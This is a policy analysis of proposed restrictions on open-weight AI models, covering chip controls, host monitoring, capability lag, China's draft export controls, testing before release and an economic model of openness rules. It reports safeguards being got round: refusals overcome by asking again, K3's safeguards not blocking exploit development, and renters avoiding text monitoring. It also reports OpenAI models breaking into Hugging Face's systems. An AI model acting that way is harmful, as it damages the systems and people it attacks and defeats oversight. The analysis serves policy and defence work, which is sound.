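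This is a problem for Lambert's argument, because attackers can now get the software, the second item on his list, as easily as the weights. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most common of these programs. The mention of resellers also shows that some attackers can get closed models and may prefer them. The NCSC did not estimate how many attacks used open models, so nobody can tell from its report how many would have happened without them.

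The attacks were also unsophisticated. According to the NCSC, they exploited familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The software is noisy and, for now, easy to detect. The attackers gained speed and persistence at a low price, so the NCSC's evidence is more about many cheap attacks on poorly defended targets than about a few devastating ones.

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and again in September, and found no detectable increase. However, the second poll came just as the NCSC began to see the rise, and the agency was describing attacks on organisations, which individuals may never hear about.

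### Chip controls

Dario Amodei would restrict the supply of chips to China instead of banning weights, though in his July statement for Anthropic he described chip smuggling as "rampant". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit the computing available to Chinese companies, although they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. Amodei's policy makes most sense against mass use. A Chinese ministry that wanted to give a model to 85,000 staff would face the same shortage of computing as Moonshot, whether it used its own model or someone else's.

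But China still gets many chips, some of them legally. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips and gets around export controls by renting computing from foreign cloud companies. The United States also allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that those licences are hard to audit and enforce, and that the sales will help China develop better models.

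Smuggling adds to the supply of chips. The roughly 4,000 chips in the case that Gomes cites could run 500 copies of K3 if they were all B300s, or about 170 if they were all H100s, which have less memory. Either number is too small to equip an army but far more than a hacking group would need.

Chip controls do almost nothing to stop a lone attacker. A criminal in Europe or the United States can rent eight chips without breaking any export rule, and a criminal elsewhere can pay for K3 by the token. A sanctioned group with no access to foreign cloud companies would have more trouble, but it could still use stolen accounts or smuggled hardware.

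### Identity checks by cloud companies

The Institute for Security and Technology calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" because renting chips avoids the controls on physical exports. The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress was considering in February, would clarify that American export law covers some foreign use of chips in American data centres. Cloud companies would then have to check who their customers were, much as banks do. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 that would have required similar checks, as well as reports on foreign customers who trained large models, but it never took effect.

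Identity checks would probably stop careless criminals and some amateurs, and they would leave records for investigators. A foreign government could get around the checks by setting up a front company, and a professional criminal could do so by using someone else's identity, but both would have to do more work and run a greater risk of getting caught.

A cloud company can easily notice a customer who wants thousands of chips to train a model, and it might scrutinize an order for the 100 in Lambert's estimate. But an order for eight chips is routine, and the customer may need them for only a day. A rule that caught someone running K3 privately would therefore also have to cover a very large number of ordinary businesses and researchers.

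American rules would also push some customers towards foreign hosts. After the June order that shut down Claude Fable 5, the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". These are legitimate customers who want a dependable service, but attackers could use the same foreign hosts.

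### Monitoring by hosts

A host that sells tokens can check customers' identities and also monitor their requests, because its servers process the text. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals and closer monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk. An attacker who keeps trying may still get a request through, since the model did not refuse the other 8.5%, but a host that notices the attempts can close the account.

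Hosts of open-weight models could monitor their customers in the same way, and a government could require this of hosts within its reach. For this to work, every host would have to monitor closely, because someone banned by one of K3's hosts can get the same model from another. OpenRouter alone lists 131 providers. By comparison, a customer whom Anthropic bans from Claude has to find a reseller or use a different model.

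Text monitoring also covers only customers who buy tokens. A company that rents out whole servers normally sees who pays and how heavily the chips are used, but not what the customer's model writes. Banks and hospitals rent servers partly for that privacy and would object to losing it. An attacker who rents a server for $770 a day can therefore avoid text monitoring but not an identity check, and an attacker who owns the hardware can avoid both.

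Monitoring would mostly stop people who take the easiest route: amateurs, impulsive offenders, and criminals who want to run many cheap attacks without managing their own servers. The NCSC's report suggests that this last group is already causing trouble, so monitoring is more useful than it might seem from such a short list.

### How long the cost will matter

All three controls work best when running a dangerous model takes a lot of hardware, and the amount needed is likely to fall each year. Epoch AI's slowest estimate is that the price of a fixed level of performance falls ninefold a year. If the cost of a private copy fell at that rate, Lambert's $10,000 a day would drop to about $1,100 after one year and $120 after two.

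The cost of running a private copy will probably fall more slowly than token prices. Token prices drop partly because hosts get better at serving many users together, which doesn't help someone running a model alone, who still needs enough memory for all the weights. Private copies will become much cheaper only if memory does, or if smaller models become able to do what large ones do now.

When that happens, the same smuggled chips will run more copies, and an order for a private server will look even more like any other small order. Once a dangerous model fits on a home computer, people will be able to use it without a cloud company or host. Cheaper inference also makes bulk attacks more practical. A thousand runs at $168 each cost $168,000, which many criminal groups would hesitate to spend. At a ninth of the price, they would cost less than $19,000.

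Lambert's argument therefore holds for a private copy of the largest models, which most individuals will be unable to afford for perhaps another year or two. But anyone with a few hundred dollars can already pay for a single harmful use, so the argument doesn't hold there. Governments can afford to use a model on a vast scale, but chip controls can slow them down for as long as the chips stay scarce.

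For a would-be hacker, the lag between closed and open models is a bigger obstacle than the price. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, close to AISI's July estimate of four to seven. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so if the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would arrive between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in the spring of 2026. K3 has at least partly done so. It completed The Last Ones once in July, after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April.

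## What a restriction would and would not change

Officials and their critics discussed four main kinds of restriction in 2026. A publishing ban would forbid Americans to release the weights of any model above a set level of capability. A company-use ban would forbid American companies to use Chinese models or host them for others. A testing rule would require developers to submit every model that is capable enough, open or closed, for testing before release, and would let the government block any that failed. Under an international agreement, the main producing countries would all stop their developers from publishing models above a set level of capability.

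A restriction reduces misuse only if it leaves attackers with worse models than they would otherwise have had. A publishing ban would have achieved very little in late 2026, because most capable open-weight models were Chinese. Hedlin gives GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples.

The ban would matter more if an American company were about to publish a better open-weight model, and Meta is the most likely to do so. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on it in April, when the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. In the first five months of the year, the best open models were on average 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. If points convert evenly into months, publishing Muse Spark's weights would have moved the best open models forward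 by a little under two months, and a ban that stopped Meta would have delayed that progress by about as long.

### Whether releases would continue elsewhere

The day after the Commerce Department's June directive on Fable 5, Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and advertised it as a model any company in any country could run on its own hardware. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare presents both releases as responses to the directive. Zhipu's advertising may have been a response, but training a model takes much longer than a day, so GLM-5.2 was surely coming anyway. This is a bigger problem for a publishing ban than a deliberate response would be, because it means the supply of open-weight models hardly depended on American policy.

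The effect of a restriction depends on Chinese policy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with the many observers who took Xi Jinping's July speech as an unqualified endorsement of open weights. Xi offered four views on AI, and the one after openness was about risk awareness, security and "controllability". He ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

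The Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not consider K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 an unacceptable risk. Publishing weights also benefits China. It puts Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and helps start-ups attract money and staff when they have too few chips to serve everyone themselves.

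*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) also describes openness as a deliberate response to scarce computing. Leading Chinese AI founders say this scarcity leaves the country about two years behind the United States. But Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

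Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end this policy. Anyone trying to organise a protest online in China faces identity checks and surveillance, with or without a good model. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be a more plausible reason to end it.

Nine days before Xi spoke, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In August, Cheung and Wang described an emerging tiered system in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

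On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites or apps. One stated purpose was to prevent the misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, which is close to the trigger Webster had in mind. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

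*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a CNAS commentary, describes the draft as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. The Commerce Ministry calls it routine and says it is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The text supports a reading between the two. Most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Anything already public would be exempt, so the controls would not apply to GLM-5.3, whose weights people could download while the draft was open for comment. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, but it seems a developer might still need permission before posting a new model with restricted capabilities.

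The exemption for APIs also gives Chinese developers a reason to sell access instead of publishing weights. If many of them did, foreign customers would have to send their data to the developers' servers. An American company that now runs K3 on its own machines would then have a worse security problem.

Some developers have stopped publishing their best models even though no government ordered them to. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus behind an API, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an April report that several Chinese laboratories had begun to withhold their newest weights because they could not afford to train expensive models and then give them away. The article predicts that China will open some models and close others. So far companies have done both. Alibaba later announced an open model with 2.4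 trillion parameters, and Meta planned to publish Muse Spark's successor.

When Lambert wrote in July that attackers could get a model as long as China permitted it, there was little reason to expect China to stop permitting it. After October, China still seems likely to keep permitting most models, but less likely to do so for those with the strongest hacking abilities, the ones that worry both governments.

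### What an agreement would need

An agreement would need few members, because the developers that can train a near-frontier model are in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, with South Korea not far behind. Breaches would be easy to detect, because a developer cannot publish weights in secret. But people would already have copies by the time other governments noticed, so each government would have to prevent breaches by its own developers.

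The harder problem is that China would give up more in the bargain. The leading American developers already keep their best weights private, while Chinese developers publish theirs to make up for a shortage of chips. Beijing would presumably want something in return, and the obvious offer is chips, which Amodei and others want to withhold for separate reasons.

In September, the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. That gives them a place to discuss a restriction. China's draft controls also single out malicious code, one of the dangers American officials worry about most. An agreement limited to models with strong hacking or biological abilities therefore looks more achievable than a general ceiling.

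Countries that produce no strong models of their own would have no say in a restriction but would bear some of the burden. A September essay in Lawfare warns that free Chinese open weights could create the same kind of dependence as the subsidised telecoms equipment that China supplied to poorer countries 20 years ago. Ethiopia needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some control over its network. However, if the producers agreed to withhold their best weights, these countries would have to rent access to the strongest models, which would make them even more dependent.

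### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Attackers would have to wait that long even without a restriction, and any delay from a restriction would add to the wait.

Open models lag the best closed models in general ability by four months, according to the most cited estimate. Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated it for Epoch AI from ECI scores since January, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Their previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The scores are imprecise. K2.6's plausible range is 148 to 159 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5's is 155 to 166, so the ranges overlap, although K2.6's central estimate is clearly lower.

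AISI, the UK institute, measured only hacking ability, using two methods. In the first, it gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to some that need an expert, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then looked for the earlier closed model with a similar success rate. In the second, it ran each model ten times through The Last Ones, its small simulated company network, and compared how many steps the models completed. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks.

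Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a later estimate, from October, based on a version of the ECI for cyber skills. *How far behind are open models* instead compares 17 benchmarks, nine with public data and eight with private data.

| What the researchers compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 months for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
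| Simulated company network, July 2026 | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to distrust the shorter estimates of the lag. A developer can tune a model to a public test on purpose, or by accident if the questions turn up in the training data. If open developers do this more than closed ones, the real lag is longer than four months.

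It is also unclear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap in hacking has narrowed. But Edwards and Emberson found that the gap in general ability had widened slightly.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve suddenly, as they did in April. The US testing centre CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier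 US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged about 76% on it.

### What a delay is worth if prevention fails

Suppose a rule only delays the public's access to a dangerous model by six months. If the rule stays in force, it delays later models by six months too, so defenders always have six months more than they would have had. AISI calls the existing lag "preparation time", during which people with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

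The value of that time depends on whether defenders can use it to make a lasting improvement. When programmers fix a security flaw in Firefox, for example, the changed code becomes public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the change to find the flaw. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A few more months without GLM-5.3 would not have removed the problem, because every release has new flaws. But Mozilla could have used those months to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would also help against every later model.

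Some defences take much longer to build, especially in biology. Even then, a short delay helps because the danger exists for fewer months. On Greenblatt's estimate of about 100,000 deaths a year from open models that help amateurs make biological weapons, a four-month delay would save about 33,000 lives and a seven-month delay about 58,000, even if defenders did nothing with the time. One researcher's rough guess is a weak basis for policy, but the calculation shows why people who believe in the danger are not persuaded by the objection that a ban would gain only a few months.

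A restriction delays ordinary users as long as it delays attackers, so its benefit has to come from the few models and skills that are much more useful to attackers than to everyone else.

Rules that act on hosts also work for only a limited time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. If that continues, a government that relies on hosts to control a given level of ability has about a year after the first closed model reaches that level before people can run an equally capable model at home.

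### What testing before release can achieve

Testing a closed model partly means testing its safeguards, but this makes little sense for an open model, because users can remove them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, but the testers mostly overcame this by asking again a few times. K3's safeguards did not block exploit development at all.

Testers can instead fine-tune the model for hacking or biology and then measure how capable it has become, as OpenAI did in 2025 before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss. A government can use the result to judge whether publication would give attackers something they don't already have, although testing cannot make a model safe.

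In July AISI planned to test K3 after Moonshot had published the weights, too late for a bad result to stop anyone from downloading them. A rule requiring tests before release would fix this for American developers, but Moonshot would submit K3 early only if it wanted access to American hosts and customers, as MacCarthy hopes.

A test can also miss abilities that appear later. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its tools to them. Attackers have unlimited time to do that tuning, and the software keeps improving. If an ability is discovered late, a closed model's developer can respond, but a regulator cannot undo an open release it has approved. This is a reason for a margin of safety, though a margin would also keep some harmless models from being published.

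Regulators could reasonably define "dangerous" in different ways, and the threshold they chose would determine how much the rule restricted. If they had blocked only open models more dangerous than the closed models already on sale, GLM-5.2 would have passed easily. If they had blocked any model that could complete The Last Ones on its own, K3 would have been blocked, because it succeeded in one of ten attempts.

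Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse requests, at least in biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

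But the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. They were also tiny compared with K3, and a much stronger model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering seems even less promising against hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has most of the skills it needs to exploit them. Only the developer can filter, and only before training starts, so a government can't add filtering to a foreign model afterwards. A testing rule could still reward filtering by letting filtered models through.

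### How Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Supporters of open weights often cite how Hugging Face responded when OpenAI's models broke into part of its systems in July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried using leading closed models, through commercial APIs, to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker.

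The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. They say that it did in hours what would usually take days, and that no stolen credentials or attacker data left their systems. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI took responsibility five days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) adds that one of the models involved in the attack was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI had not yet released it. An open model thus helped to stop an attack by closed models.

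Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic who finds this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

The episode is good evidence against a company-use ban in particular. Hugging Face is an American company, so the ban would have made its response illegal unless it exempted emergencies. A publishing ban would not have affected GLM-5.2, because it is a Chinese model, and a testing rule would have affected it only if it failed the tests.

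Hugging Face's experience is weaker evidence for open weights in general. Closed developers could solve much of the problem by approving security teams in advance for versions with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI now does for some users. But a company would still have to send stolen passwords to somebody else's server during an attack. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one.

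### Prices

A company that had to give up Chinese models would often pay more. On the hacking tasks that AISI used to compare costs, switching from GLM-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 would multiply the bill by about 2.5, and switching from DeepSeek V4-Pro to Opus 4.5 would multiply it by about 45. But on a broader set of tests, K3 was only 9% cheaper per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, so switching from K3 to Sol might raise a company's costs only slightly.

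The increase would be smaller if customers moved to open models from other countries. American hosts could serve models from Nvidia, Thinking Machines or the Abu Dhabi university on the chips that now run K3. Customers would get somewhat lower quality, but competition among hosts would still hold the price down.

Ben Thompson doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to serve. Customers would lose from a ban whether or not he is right, but the answer affects who would gain. If he is right, Chinese prices are low mainly because sellers accept thin margins, and a ban would move money from customers to American developers without changing the amount of computing needed. If Chinese models are cheaper to serve, the same work would also require more chips under a ban.

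It is harder to say how much open models have forced closed developers to lower their prices. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Yet Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on serving customers tripled to more than $5 in the first half of 2026, while open models were taking a growing share of tokens on OpenRouter. This suggests that price pressure was not strong, though K3 came out after that period and chips were scarce throughout it.

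### An economic model of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out how a developer responds to a rule about openness. It models a penalty for keeping a model closed, the reverse of a ban on open ones. The EU's AI Act works somewhat like this, because it exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork that closed ones require.

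The game has two players. A developer has a general model with performance α₀ and chooses how open to make it, on a scale ω from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). A specialist company then adapts the model to a particular use, which raises its performance to α₁. Their shared revenue equals α₁, and they bargain over the developer's share, δ. Opening the model reduces the developer's direct revenue but gives it a reputational benefit ε and shifts the cost of running the model, c, to the specialist. A regulator sets an openness threshold θ and a penalty p for any model below it.

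The specialist's best choice is

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) ÷ 2

With c at 0.01, one of the values used in the paper, a fully open model gains 0.495 in performance from the specialist's work, and an almost closed one gains almost nothing. If a ban forced a fully open model to close, the final product's performance would therefore fall by a third for a weak model (α₀ = 1) but by only 9% for a strong one (α₀ = 5). The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison between the two models is meaningful.

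The developer keeps its model closed and pays the penalty if

p < θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

The right-hand side is what the developer loses by opening the model enough to comply. With a threshold of 0.5, an equal split of revenue, a reputational benefit of 0.1, and performance of 1 before and after adaptation, the penalty would have to reach about 0.7, or 70% of total revenue, before the developer complied. A smaller penalty would cost the developer money without making the model more open. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the developer may not release the model at all.

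In the game, without any restriction, developers keep strong models closed and release weaker ones partly open. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b (ECI score 140.8) two days before it released the closed GPT-5 (150.0). For weak models, a well-chosen penalty can leave both the developer and the specialist better off, but for strong models a penalty can only move income from the developer to the specialist.

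The same reasoning suggests that a publishing ban would do little harm to the leading developers, who would have kept their best models closed anyway, and would mainly hurt followers and the companies that adapt the followers' models. But the game has only one developer, so it can't be used to study how Moonshot uses free weights to win customers from OpenAI, which is central to the real dispute. It also leaves out safety risks, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, and its results depend on assumed cost formulas. It is a reasonable guide to incentives but can't be used to predict the size of any effect.

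### The four rules compared

No country has tried any of these rules on open weights, so nobody has measured their effects directly. In the table, "measured" means that someone has observed a fact closely related to the effect, and "inferred" means that the entry is a judgement. The table covers the case where the courts uphold each rule and existing copies stay in circulation.

| Effect on | Publishing ban | Company-use ban | Testing rule | International agreement |
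|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | American releases above the threshold stop (inferred). Most capable open models are already Chinese (measured). | Chinese releases continue for other markets (inferred). | American developers hold back models that fail. Foreign ones can ignore the rule unless they want American hosts (inferred). | Largest reduction, if every country with strong developers joins (inferred). |
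| Legitimate use | Little change while Chinese models remain legal (inferred). | Large loss. Chinese models handled more than half of OpenRouter's tokens in late November (measured). | Small loss if the threshold is high, large if it is low (inferred). | Everyone loses the strongest open models, including countries with no say (inferred). |
| Misuse | Almost no delay at present. Perhaps two months if it stops a release like Muse Spark (inferred from measured scores). | Little effect on skilled attackers. Some inconvenience for those who rely on American hosts (inferred). | Delays the models that fail. Testing cannot make refusals last, since users can remove them (measured). | Longest delay, lasting until a developer outside the agreement catches up (inferred). |
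| Prices | Little change (inferred). | Higher for many users. The alternatives cost from about 10% more to 45 times as much per task in the comparisons available (prices measured, switching inferred). | Small rise from the cost of testing (inferred). | Less pressure on closed developers at the top of the market (inferred). |
| Research | Americans study Chinese weights instead of new domestic ones (inferred). | Universities are unaffected if the ban covers only companies. Company laboratories lose access (inferred). | More evidence about what models can do, if regulators publish the results (inferred). | Outside researchers need special access to study the strongest models (inferred). |
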